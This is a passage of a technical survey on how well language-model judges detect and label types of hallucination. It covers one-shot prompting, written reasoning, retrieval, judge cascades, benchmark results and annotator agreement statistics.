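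One example can clarify only one or two boundaries between labels. On HADTest, GPT-4o's prompt contained one hallucinated example for eleven labels, and the model mislabelled far more errors than HAD-14B, which Xu and colleagues had trained on thousands of examples. This evidence that examples can teach boundaries is indirect, because training changes the model itself and a prompt does not.

The third effect, imitation, could look like an improvement. The judge may become more likely to give a label that has just appeared in the prompt. It would then catch more errors of that type, but would also apply the label where it does not belong.

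DiaHalu offers little evidence that models copy the label of the example they are given. With the example, GPT-4's largest increase was in its use of the reasoning label. Gemini used no label more than two additional times. ChatGPT's scores suggest that it used the irrelevance label several more times, always wrongly. If all three models received the same example, copying one label cannot explain all of these changes. Chen and colleagues describe the example only as a sample, so it is also unclear which label GPT-4 would have copied.

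### How an average can hide the change

The table below uses invented data for 150 hallucinated dialogues, 50 of each type. A judge labels them once zero-shot and once with the Lyon exchange as an example of overreliance. Rows show the correct label, columns show the judge's label, and each cell gives the number of dialogues.

| Correct label | Zero-shot: non-factual | Zero-shot: overreliance | Zero-shot: incoherence | One-shot: non-factual | One-shot: overreliance | One-shot: incoherence |
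|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 40 | 4 | 6 | 31 | 14 | 5 |
| Overreliance | 20 | 25 | 5 | 12 | 34 | 4 |
| Incoherence | 8 | 4 | 38 | 7 | 5 | 38 |

With the example, the judge's recall on overreliance rises from 50% to 68%, while its recall on non-factual replies falls from 80% to 62%. These changes barely show in the averages. The judge labels 103 dialogues correctly in both runs, so micro F1 stays at 0.687, and macro F1 rises only from 0.683 to 0.688.

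The full table also helps show whether the judge is imitating the example or has a better understanding of the boundary between overreliant and non-factual replies. With the example, the judge uses the overreliance label 53 times instead of 33, but only nine of the 20 extra uses are correct, so its precision on that label falls from 76% to 64%. If the example had taught the boundary well, the judge would have moved overreliant replies out of the non-factual column without also moving ten genuinely non-factual replies into the overreliance column.

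### What a fair test would need

To find out how an example in the prompt affects a model's use of DiaHalu's five labels, researchers would need at least one run for each label, with an example of that label in the prompt. If the model's use of a label rises mainly when the prompt includes an example of it, imitation is a likely cause.

Each label also needs several examples, because a single example has a topic, a length and a style as well as a label, and any of these could influence the judge. An example of incoherence about train times might help with other conversations about trains but not with chit-chat. Five examples for each of five labels would require 25 one-shot runs. The examples should come from dialogues outside the test set so that the judge doesn't see any of the answers.

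If a prompt contains several examples, their order should vary too. The last example may have more influence simply because it is closest to the dialogue the judge has to label. Running the same examples in different orders would show how much of the change comes from their position.

A prompt whose only example contains a hallucination may bias the judge towards reporting one, so clean examples matter. GPT-4's 21 extra labels in the one-shot test are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues reduced the risk by giving their general models one clean and one hallucinated example, but the models could still copy the one error label in the prompt. DiaHalu's type prompt would need a further change to use a clean example, because it states that every dialogue contains an error and offers no answer for a clean one.

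Researchers should also repeat the zero-shot run, since some models give different answers to an identical prompt. If two zero-shot runs differ by four incoherence labels, a drop of four in the one-shot run could be the same variation rather than an effect of the added example.

### Written reasoning in DiaHalu

In written reasoning, often called chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Chen and colleagues tested it on detection only. Their prompt lists the error types again and gives the judge the same five checks for all four kinds of conversation. The judge should compare each reply with known facts, the topic and the rest of the conversation, then look for errors of logic and for replies to incorrect statements.

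With written reasoning, GPT-4's F1 rose from 67.23 to 74.07 on mathematics dialogues but fell from 45.83 to 34.42 on knowledge-grounded ones. Chen and colleagues write that written reasoning helped, apart from drops of about one point for Gemini and ChatGPT in chit-chat, but GPT-4's 11-point drop does not fit that summary.

With the checklist, GPT-4's balanced accuracy fell along with its F1. Without the checklist, it found 55 of the 172 knowledge-grounded dialogues with a hallucination and raised 13 false alarms, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.63. The lower F1 fits several sets of counts. If GPT-4 found 37 hallucinations and raised six false alarms, it was more cautious and its balanced accuracy was 0.59. If it found 53 and raised 83 false alarms, its balanced accuracy was 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Every other set of counts that fits gives an even lower balanced accuracy.

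The gain on mathematics is less certain. GPT-4 could have reached an F1 of 74.07 by finding 80 hallucinations with six false alarms, all 130 with 91 false alarms, or something in between. Balanced accuracy would be 0.78 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, compared with 0.70 without the checklist. The gain is probably real, but GPT-4 may simply have flagged more dialogues.

It makes sense that written reasoning would help a judge more with mathematics dialogues than with knowledge-grounded ones. In one of DiaHalu's mathematics dialogues, a speaker says that 16.043 divided by 4.211 is 3.5. A judge that writes out the division gets about 3.81 and can detect the error. In a knowledge-grounded dialogue, the assistant says that bears habitually sit on chairs. Writing out extra steps gives the judge no new information about bears, and a plausible but wrong step could lead it to accept a false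 reply or reject a true one.

It is also unclear how much reasoning GPT-4 wrote. The checklist contains checks for the judge to perform but no instruction to write them down, and the basic detection prompt allows only a 0 or a 1 as the answer. If Chen and colleagues only added the checklist to that prompt, the results show the effect of more detailed instructions rather than of written reasoning.

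### Reasoning when false alarms are costly

Chegini and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning much more directly. For hallucination detection, they used six datasets in which a model answers a question from a supplied text. The judge had to decide whether the text supported the answer, either after writing out its reasoning or immediately.

The researchers used the probability that the judge assigned to "hallucinated" as a score. A judge normally flags an answer if this score is above 0.5, but a developer who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold until the judge flags at most 1% of faithful answers. Recall at that threshold shows how useful the judge would be under that limit.

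The table shows results with reasoning for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to detect hallucinations. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | False alarms, normal threshold | Recall, normal threshold | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | 4.2 | 95.6 | 57.4 | 96.0 |
| HaluEval | 15.0 | 83.4 | 43.5 | 68.3 |
| PubMedQA | 11.6 | 85.0 | 20.6 | 59.6 |
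| RAGTruth | 12.2 | 75.6 | 6.9 | 32.5 |
| FinanceBench | 36.2 | 76.0 | 5.0 | 17.2 |
| DROP | 45.0 | 76.4 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| Weighted average | 17.3 | 82.9 | 35.4 | 60.5 |

A strict limit on false alarms matters when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination. At the normal threshold and average rates, the judge catches about 41 of the 50 but raises 164 false alarms, so one flag in five is correct. At the 1% limit, it catches about 18 and raises about ten false alarms, so nearly two flags in three are correct.

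Reasoning generally made the judges more accurate at the normal threshold but lowered their recall at the 1% limit. Chegini and colleagues attribute the lower recall to overconfidence. They interrupted the reasoning after each token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probability of each verdict. In cases that ended as false alarms, the average probability of the wrong verdict rose steadily during the reasoning to near certainty.

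Raising the threshold cannot remove these mistakes without a large loss of recall. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 faithful answers, and at most ten false alarms are allowed. If 30 of those answers score 0.99, the threshold has to be above 0.99, and the judge misses every hallucination that scores 0.99 or less. Without reasoning, wrong verdicts tend to have more moderate scores, so a higher threshold removes more of them.

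The paper's most striking comparison is in detecting harmful text, where recall at the 1% limit was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The pattern for hallucinations was similar on most datasets, but CovidQA, which contains questions about COVID-19, was a clear exception. There, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Chegini and colleagues explain that reasoning led to very few false alarms on this dataset even at the normal threshold, where the rate was only 2.4%.

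Averaging the two scores for each answer worked better than using either alone. On CovidQA, the average raised QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit to 79.2%, and on the other datasets it roughly matched or beat the better of the two settings. However, the judge has to assess every answer twice.

Chegini and colleagues also tried telling the judge to flag a text only if it was at least a certain percentage sure, but they tested this only on harmful text. On one dataset, asking for 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% limit, although answering without reasoning still gave better results overall. This suggests that one sentence in the prompt can change a judge's scores considerably, which is another reason to keep the rest of the prompt identical when testing examples.

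Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number was less useful than reading its probabilities. In the tests on harmful text, QwQ-32B without reasoning had an average recall of 30.6% using the probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. Chegini and colleagues think the stated numbers are too coarse for setting a precise threshold. If many texts receive "95", the developer has to flag all of them or none.

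None of these tests involved identifying the type of hallucination. The results suggest an approach that researchers could test, which is to use the scores to decide whether to flag an answer and written reasoning only to choose the label. Overconfidence would then do less harm, because faulty reasoning could produce a wrong label but not an extra false alarm.

### Retrieved passages and HAD's factual labels

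Xu and colleagues used Wikipedia to give HAD-14B the background knowledge it seemed to lack. They searched with the task and the model's output as a combined query, retrieved a relevant paragraph and inserted it into the task input. The table shows F1 for the four factual labels on HADTest.

| Label | Items | Without passages | With passages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | 66 | 35.90 | 37.84 | +1.94 |
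| Factual inference error | 54 | 26.87 | 52.17 | +25.30 |
| Fabricated entity | 74 | 81.48 | 97.99 | +16.51 |
| Fictional attribution | 67 | 70.48 | 87.88 | +17.40 |

The score for recall errors hardly moved, which is surprising because a single wrong fact, such as a date, should be the easiest kind of error to correct from an encyclopedia. The simplest counts that fit the scores are 21 correct answers both with and without the passages, and six fewer false alarms with them.

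The labelling rules may explain this. Under HAD's criteria, a claim contradicts the input if the input alone can refute it. Xu and colleagues put the retrieved passage into the input. If an answer says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 and the passage gives 1889, "contradiction with input content" becomes a reasonable label, but the test still counts only "factual recall error" as correct. A judge could therefore use the passage correctly and be marked wrong. A confusion table for the run with passages would show whether this happened, but the F1 scores for the four factual labels do not.

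Inventions do not have this problem, because a passage is unlikely to contradict something that does not exist. The scores are consistent with HAD-14B recognising 73 of the 74 fabricated entities with passages and 55 without them. But it is unclear how one paragraph could show that an entity is invented. A search for the "Sapphire Lattice" might return a paragraph about tropical seas that does not mention it, and HAD-14B may have taken the absence as a sign of invention. This approach would work well on HADTest, where so many unfamiliar names are inventions, but badly on real answers about obscure things that exist. Giving the model an unrelated paragraph would show how much of the gain depends on the passage's content.

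Xu and colleagues conclude from the large gain on inference errors that the model depends especially on outside knowledge when it has to connect several facts. This is plausible, but the starting score of 26.87 is doubtful, partly because some of HAD-14B's outputs seem to be missing from the results without passages. If fewer outputs were missing from the run with passages, some of the gain did not come from outside knowledge. The gains on inventions are uncertain for the same reason.

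### Retrieval when the evidence is incomplete

ChatGPT's results on FAVABench were also mixed. When Mishra and colleagues gave it retrieved passages, its scores rose for some of the six labels and fell for others. This could be because a passage that gives the right name or date helps the judge recognise a contradiction, while a set of passages that omits a true detail may lead it to call that detail invented or unverifiable. The small number of examples, especially of relation errors, adds to the uncertainty.

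Whether retrieval helps therefore depends on the type of error and on what the search finds. One passage with the right date is enough to show that a claimed date is wrong, but a judge can safely call a claim unsupported only if the passages would include it if it were true. Tan and colleagues' tests on inserted errors came close to meeting this condition, which may be why the model they call o3 did best on invented and unverifiable claims in those tests.

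A web search can't help check some claims made in conversation, such as whether an invented persona has a brother. Chen and colleagues searched Google only for the knowledge-grounded and mathematics dialogues, and report that the searches helped with detection. They left out task-oriented dialogues and chit-chat because these concern everyday life or imaginary situations.

For the task-oriented dialogues, Vukovic and colleagues turned each conversation into a database that a model could query for evidence. Such a database also contains the speakers' mistakes. It can show that two statements about a bus timetable disagree, but not which of them is true.

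## Current judges compared type by type

Most of the tests described so far used older models, and each covered only one kind of text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, an October 2026 study, compared six recent judges on five types of hallucination. Five of the judges are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing text. These are jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, clef from Cloudflare, pplx from Perplexity and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI. The sixth, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, is a general model that writes its verdict and an estimate of the probability.

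Decision models are much cheaper and faster. Judging all 9,852 items cost about $31 with gpt-6-sol, which took 2.1 seconds per response on average, and 21 cents with pplx, which took 0.3 seconds.

### Five yes-or-no questions

The researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of the five types in Huang and colleagues' survey. For example, the true but unfaithful claim about Gustave Eiffel's company would get a "yes" for context inconsistency and a "no" for factual contradiction.

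The items on factual contradiction and factual fabrication come from FAVABench and HADTest. Those on context inconsistency come from RAGTruth, which contains answers that six models wrote from supplied material. Those on logical inconsistency come from ContraDoc, a set of documents with contradictions written into them, and ROSCOE, a set of step-by-step solutions. The items on instruction inconsistency come from IF-RewardBench, where annotators checked answers against lists of requirements. The table gives balanced accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100.

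| Type | Items | Items with the error | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 1,621 | 344 | 81.61 | 78.93 (pplx) |
| Factual fabrication | 1,616 | 339 | 82.05 | 82.72 (gpt-6-luna) |
| Context inconsistency | 2,675 | 943 | 82.65 | 82.66 (pplx) |
| Logical inconsistency | 1,646 | 538 | 77.14 | 73.28 (pplx) |
| Instruction inconsistency | 2,294 | 1,600 | 78.88 | 71.08 (pplx) |

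These scores measure how well a judge detects one type at a time, not whether it can tell the types apart. For the fabrication question, the researchers left out answers whose only factual error was a contradiction, and for the contradiction question they left out those whose only factual error was a fabrication. A judge that answered "yes" to any factual error could therefore do well on both questions.

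### Equal scores from opposite mistakes

On context inconsistency, gpt-6-sol and pplx have almost the same balanced accuracy. gpt-6-sol missed fewer of the hallucinated answers (5.9%, against 31.5% for pplx) but falsely flagged more of the clean ones (28.8%, against 3.2%).

Suppose each judge checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 are hallucinated. gpt-6-sol would catch 47 of the 50 but raise 274 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. pplx would catch 34 and raise 30 false alarms, so just over half of its flags would be correct. gpt-6-sol would therefore raise about 19 extra false alarms for every extra hallucination it caught, which may be worthwhile for drug doses but probably not for restaurant tips. If half of the answers were hallucinated, it would raise only one extra false alarm per extra catch.

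The next table shows the balanced accuracy of both judges on each dataset, with the percentages of errors they missed and of clean items they falsely flagged.

| Type and dataset | gpt-6-sol: score | gpt-6-sol: missed | gpt-6-sol: false alarms | pplx: score | pplx: missed | pplx: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, FAVABench | 67.3 | 17 | 48 | 65.2 | 28 | 42 |
| Contradiction, HADTest | 80.4 | 28 | 12 | 76.8 | 41 | 6 |
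| Fabrication, FAVABench | 68.4 | 41 | 22 | 63.8 | 56 | 16 |
| Fabrication, HADTest | 92.6 | 8 | 7 | 94.8 | 8 | 3 |
| Context, RAGTruth | 82.7 | 6 | 29 | 82.7 | 31 | 3 |
| Logic, ContraDoc | 77.7 | 31 | 13 | 75.0 | 45 | 5 |
| Logic, ROSCOE | 65.2 | 63 | 7 | 67.2 | 58 | 7 |
| Instructions, IF-RewardBench | 78.9 | 14 | 28 | 71.1 | 41 | 17 |

All six judges missed logical inconsistencies far more often than they raised false alarms about them. They differed on instructions, where pplx missed many violations, while jev falsely flagged 56% of the answers that met every requirement and gpt-6-luna flagged 89%.

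### Differences between types or between datasets

On HADTest, all six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrication than on contradiction, but there was no consistent gap on FAVABench. The researchers therefore caution that they cannot separate the effect of the error type from that of the dataset. Belikova and Rykov make the general point that a score depends on both the detector and the test set. The gap on HADTest may simply be due to GPT-4o's fabrications being easy to spot.

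Combining datasets creates another problem. On contradictions, gpt-6-sol's combined score of 81.61 is higher than its score on either dataset. This is possible because FAVABench supplied 65% of the items with a contradiction, while HADTest supplied 88% of the items without one. Consider a rule that flags every FAVABench answer and no HADTest answer:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{224}{344} + \frac{1{,}124}{1{,}277}\right) = 0.766$$

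This rule scores higher than jev, d1 and clef on the combined items without checking any facts. A similar rule for logical inconsistency, which flags every ContraDoc document and no ROSCOE solution, would score 71.8, close to the best decision model's 73.28. The judges did not know which dataset an item came from, but gpt-6-sol falsely flagged 48% of clean answers in FAVABench and 12% in HADTest. This difference between datasets has a similar effect on the combined score.

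Scores for single datasets are safer to compare than combined scores, and they change some of the conclusions. gpt-6-luna has the best combined score on fabrication but is not the best judge on either dataset. On logical inconsistency, gpt-6-sol's four-point lead over pplx almost disappears if the two datasets count equally. Its lead of almost eight points on instructions does not depend on how datasets are weighted, because all those items come from one dataset, but nobody has shown that it holds on others.

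### Which errors the judges miss

Some errors are much harder to detect than others of the same type. The researchers used the datasets' own annotations to break down each judge's recall, given here in per cent.

| Errors | pplx | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Context: one unsupported span | 57 | 91 |
| Context: three or more spans | 96 | 99 |
| Context: only subtle spans | 42 | 78 |
| Instructions: one broken requirement | 46 | 76 |
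| Instructions: three or more broken | 74 | 98 |
| Logic: contradictory sentence added | 91 | 93 |
| Logic: sentence replaced by a contradictory one | 32 | 53 |

An answer with several errors gives the judge several chances to notice one. The large drop for replaced sentences probably occurs because the replacement removes the statement that the new sentence most directly contradicts. The judge must then find a less obvious conflict elsewhere in the document.

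gpt-6-sol caught 90% of contradictions involving a negation or a number, but only 40% of those involving a change of perspective or emotion. Its balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50) was 84 on ROSCOE's arithmetic solutions, but ranged from 48 to 61 on the other three groups of reasoning tasks. ROSCOE's label also covers incoherent reasoning, which was not in the judges' prompt, so the difference in definitions may explain some of these misses.

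pplx's good result on context inconsistency depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. Its balanced accuracy was 85 for answers by Llama 2 models but only 54 for answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. gpt-6-sol scored 78 and 80. Someone checking answers from a newer model should therefore not assume that the two judges perform equally well.

### How much confidence reveals

In this study, a judge's confidence is the probability of the verdict it chose. If the probabilities were accurate, verdicts given with 90% confidence would be right 90% of the time. All six judges were overconfident on average. Their average confidence was higher than their accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points for jev, d1, clef and pplx, 16 for gpt-6-sol and 18 for gpt-6-luna.

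High confidence was particularly uninformative for gpt-6-sol. It was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions, which included 69% of its errors. clef was that confident in only 25% of its decisions, which included 10% of its errors. The comparison is imperfect because gpt-6-sol writes its own estimate, while the decision models return theirs through their interfaces.

Confidence can still help identify errors if correct verdicts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. For the decision models, it was about 75% on fabrication, 74% on context inconsistency, 70% on contradiction and logical inconsistency, and 64% on instructions.

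A judge can also be confident when it has no useful evidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges, without a reference text, on 200 of HaluEval's answers to general requests, half of them hallucinated. jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were right on 54% to 56% of the answers, but their average confidence was 91% to 96%.

### Passing uncertain items to another judge

In a cascade, one judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to another. The October study built cascades from the three best decision models for each type, starting with the best. Each of the first two judges sent a chosen share of its items, those it was least confident about, to the next judge, and the third decided all the items it received.

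The researchers tried 36 combinations of these shares. Picking the best combination on the same items used for scoring would exaggerate the benefit, so they also picked it on four fifths of the items and scored it on the rest. The table shows the balanced accuracy from this more cautious method.

| Type | Judges, in order | Best single decision model | Cascade | gpt-6-sol | Cost as % of gpt-6-sol |
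|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | pplx, gpt-6-luna, jev | 78.93 | 81.69 | 81.61 | 1.25 |
| Fabrication | gpt-6-luna, jev, pplx | 82.72 | 84.39 | 82.05 | 3.33 |
| Context | pplx, jev | 82.66 | 84.24 | 82.65 | 1.30 |
| Logic | pplx alone | 73.28 | 73.28 | 77.14 | 0.60 |
| Instructions | pplx, clef, d1 | 71.08 | 71.44 | 78.88 | 1.56 |

The cascades beat the best single decision model by 1.6 to 2.8 points on the first three types. Their small leads over gpt-6-sol could be due to chance, so their main advantage is that they score similarly for a small fraction of the price. The gains on contradiction and fabrication also come from combined datasets, so they may partly reflect differences between FAVABench and HADTest.

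On logical inconsistency, passing any items to a second judge made the score worse. A second judge helps only if it is right where the first is wrong, and the decision models often failed on the same items. Of the items that pplx or another decision model got wrong, both got more than half wrong. A majority vote among the three models did worse than the cascade on every type, because two weaker judges could outvote the best one.

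A cascade can also end with a stronger and more expensive judge. Li and colleagues paired jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3,000 of HaluEval's short answers, with the evidence supplied. Alone, jev was right on 87.3% and GPT-6 Astra on 88.4%. When jev handed GPT-6 Astra the 17% of answers where jev's confidence was below 90%, the pair reached 99.8% of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy for 20% of its fee. Li and colleagues chose the 90% threshold after seeing the results.

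Their other tests suggest that savings shrink when the judge has to work something out. When judges chose the better of two responses, jev roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on chat quality but scored 14 points lower on mathematics and 28 points lower on logic puzzles. In a live test on 570 difficult pairs, with thresholds set in advance, the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, but it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and saved only a quarter of the fee.

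A stronger judge cannot help when the first judge is confidently wrong, because it never receives those items. It also cannot correct errors that both judges would make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of jev's most confident errors when grading answers against written criteria.

### Nine types in financial answers

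Unlike the October study, *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) asked judges to choose between types. The questions were about US company filings, and the source documents came from an existing benchmark, PHANTOM. A model tried to write a hallucinated answer of each of nine types to the same 454 questions, and a separate check confirmed which attempts had worked. The success rate ranged from 66.3% to 100% across types. Of the 4,086 usable answers, 3,654 were hallucinated.

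The original detector correctly judged whether an answer was hallucinated 80.2% of the time and correctly labelled 44.7% of the hallucinations. It never correctly used two of the nine labels, instruction drift and reasoning hallucination, perhaps because its prompt did not list them. A new two-stage prompt told the detector to decide first whether the answer was hallucinated, then choose one of eight labels. The prompt left out the ninth type, answers in PHANTOM's usual style.

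The new prompt raised detection accuracy to 95.6% and type accuracy to 56.1%. Flagging every answer would already give a detection accuracy of 89%, but the published counts imply that the detector with the new prompt missed only 163 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 18 of 432 clean answers, so both error rates are below 5%.

| Type | Hallucinated answers | Missed by original detector, % | Two-stage precision | Two-stage recall | Two-stage F1 |
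|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 452 | 5.3 | 94.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Entity | 357 | 17.6 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 83.7 |
| Temporal | 441 | 11.1 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Numerical | 400 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 86.3 | 68.3 |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 23.6 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 43.8 |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2 | 71.9 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Instruction drift | 396 | 28.5 | 82.9 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
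| PHANTOM's usual style | 301 | 46.8 | – | – | – |

The two-stage detector did well on types with a recognisable subject, such as a regulation, a name or a date, but badly on types that describe a flaw in the argument. It applied the label "unsupported inference" 1,072 times, more than twice as often as it should have, and "instruction drift" only 41 times. Unclear labels probably account for part of the low scores, because Chen and colleagues do not explain how a reasoning error differs from a reasoning hallucination, and either could also be an unsupported inference.

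The original detector tended to miss answers that differed more from the correct one. It caught a changed number more reliably than a large rewrite. The length of the source document made no measurable difference.

The main limitation is that the two-stage detector receives the correct answer as well as the question and the source. A bank checking a chatbot's replies would not have the correct answers. If the original detector didn't have them either, some of the improvement comes from the extra information rather than from the two stages.

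### Nine types in peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into reviews of machine learning papers. Judges received a faulty sentence with evidence from the paper and had to classify the error as one of nine types. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had no training for the task, and Qwen3 32B, which was trained on similar errors.

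| Type | Meaning | GPT-5.2 | Trained Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A figure differs from the paper | 66 | 91 |
| Reasoning error | The conclusion does not follow | 38 | 87 |
| Entity | A name or noun is wrong | 34 | 83 |
| Temporal | The tense, time or degree of certainty is wrong | 31 | 87 |
| Overgeneralization | The claim is broader than the evidence | 23 | 79 |
| Attribution failure | The claim has the wrong source or none | 19 | 64 |
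| Context-based meaning | The review misreads an ambiguous word or phrase | 19 | 82 |
| Hyperbole | The review exaggerates an accurate claim | 15 | 87 |
| False concatenation | The review mixes up facts about different things | 12 | 82 |

Without training, GPT-5.2 recognised wrong numbers much better than any other type of error. Several of the other labels could apply to the same sentence. For example, an exaggeration is often also an overgeneralization. Training on labelled examples helped a great deal, as it did with HAD. Qwen3 32B had inserted the errors itself, but its average score fell by no more than six points when other models inserted them.

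Detecting calculation errors may depend more on general ability than on training for the task. In *HalluScope* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, a specialised detector with 8 billion parameters had the best F1 on seven of twelve types of hallucination, but it scored only 15.8 on calculation errors, against 63.7 for GPT-5.

Lin and colleagues also tested detection on 1,161 real reviews, in which two experts found 20 hallucinations. The trained Qwen3 32B caught all 20 but also flagged 252 clean reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and wrongly flagged about three clean reviews. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained model to narrow the 1,161 reviews to 272, then having a person or a stronger model check those. Every flagged review gets a second check, unlike in a cascade based on confidence. This approach suits a first judge that misses very little,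 but 20 cases are too few to show that the trained model would rarely miss a hallucination.

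## How far the labels and scores can be trusted

Every score in the earlier sections measures how well a judge's labels match reference labels, most of which people chose or checked. If two people often disagree about an answer, a judge may lose points just for agreeing with the person whose label wasn't used as the reference. A score also depends on what the researchers told the annotators to look for, how they counted partly correct marks, and whether the errors were natural or inserted.

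### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label answers at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Klein gives the general formula for it and related measures:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, an introduction to Cohen's kappa, explains that kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

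Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same 100 answers about the Eiffel Tower:

| | Ben: hallucinated | Ben: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: hallucinated | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Ana: clean | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. If their choices were unrelated, both would flag 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the answers and both would pass 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so *p*ₑ is 0.54. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57.

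Fleiss's kappa works for three or more annotators. It counts agreeing pairs, so an answer that two of three annotators flag has one agreeing pair out of three. It calculates chance agreement from how often the annotators as a group used each label. Ana and Ben together flagged answers in 70 of their 200 decisions, or 35%, so *p*ₑ is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 and kappa is 0.56.

A third version, free-marginal kappa, assumes that a random annotator would use all the labels equally, regardless of how often people actually used each one. With two labels, *p*ₑ is always 0.5, and Ana and Ben score 0.60. The choice of formula matters much more when one label is rare. If Ana and Ben had each flagged ten answers, with five in common, they would have agreed on 90 of the 100, and Cohen's kappa would be 0.44 and free-marginal kappa 0.80.

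Annotators can each accept most labels and still agree very weakly with each other. For *HalluScope*, three annotators checked the existing labels, drawn from a list of 12 types, on the same 100 test items. Two of them accepted the labels on 80% of the items and the third on 76%. The pairs agreed on 76%, 74% and 66% of the items, which gives Cohen's kappas of only 0.25, 0.24 and 0.01. Each annotator rejected the labels on about a fifth of the items, but they hardly agreed on which ones. According to the paper, they usually agreed on whether a span was hallucinated and disagreed about its type.

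### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

The agreement figures for three of the main datasets look easy to put in order, but they measure different things.

| Dataset | Published figure | What the annotators decided | Unit | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVABench | 75.1% | Whether there is an error | Sentence | Not stated |
| FAVABench | 60.3% | The exact type of error | Sentence | Not stated |
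| AuthenHallu | Kappa of 0.591 | Whether there is a hallucination | Question and answer | Before the lead annotator settled disagreements |
| DiaHalu | Kappa of 0.8842 | Not stated | Dialogue | After discussion and voting |

Mishra and colleagues introduce the FAVABench figures as Cohen's kappa but then report them as percentages of agreement. If the 75.1% figure is plain agreement, kappa would be about 0.50 when half of the sentences contain an error, but only 0.22 when one in five does.

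AuthenHallu's Fleiss's kappa of 0.591 covers only the 200 conversations that three people labelled. If hallucinations were as common there as in the whole dataset, pairs of annotators agreed on about 82% of the answers. They may therefore have agreed more often than FAVABench's annotators, whose agreement was 75.1%, even though the kappa looks lower. Ren and colleagues give no agreement figure for the three types, so it is unclear how reliable those labels are.

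Chen and colleagues calculated DiaHalu's kappa after annotation had finished. By then the annotators had discussed difficult cases with outside experts, agreed on the scope of each label, and voted on the dialogues where they still differed. The kappa therefore seems to measure their final agreement, not how often two people would independently choose the same label. Chen and colleagues write that even humans need further discussion to label the subtypes consistently.

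They call the figure Fleiss's kappa but cite a paper on the free-marginal version. The choice of formula probably affected the figure less than the discussion did. If they used the free-marginal formula with six options (five error labels and "no hallucination"), pairs of annotators agreed on about 90% of the dialogues. The ordinary formula would then give a kappa between about 0.80 and 0.85, depending on how common each label was.

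High agreement between annotators does not guarantee correct labels. In the Pluto dialogue, DiaHalu's annotators agreed on the label "incoherence" for two replies that do not contradict each other.

### What makes people agree

Annotators agree more when they have good evidence. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition that used the HalluScore questions, two annotators compared the answers of 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. They also had a clear rule for one difficult case, which was to count a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty as an error but not as a hallucination.

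Annotators tend to agree less on a hallucination's type than on whether there is one, and even less when the types are finer. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, the Arabic dataset, experts labelled the answers and reviewers then checked their work. They agreed most on whether an answer contained a hallucination, less on its broad type (kappa 0.86), and least on its finer type (0.80). Two independent annotators might agree less than this, because the reviewers' task included verifying the experts' labels.

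*HIVE* (2026), which describes a hallucination detector, reports that people agreed less on the type of hallucination than on whether an answer was correct. It therefore treats the detector's accuracy on types as a secondary measure.

Some types seem particularly unclear. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compares a model's labels with human ones on records of AI agents carrying out industrial tasks. Kappa was at least 0.595 for types that a reader can check in one place, such as factual errors. It was at most 0.211 for logical and referential errors, which require comparing several steps. The paper attributes the low figures to real ambiguity, since two qualified reviewers may disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a bad inference. That is plausible, but the model's own mistakes could also lower its agreement with people. Comparing labels made independently by two people would show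 which explanation is right.

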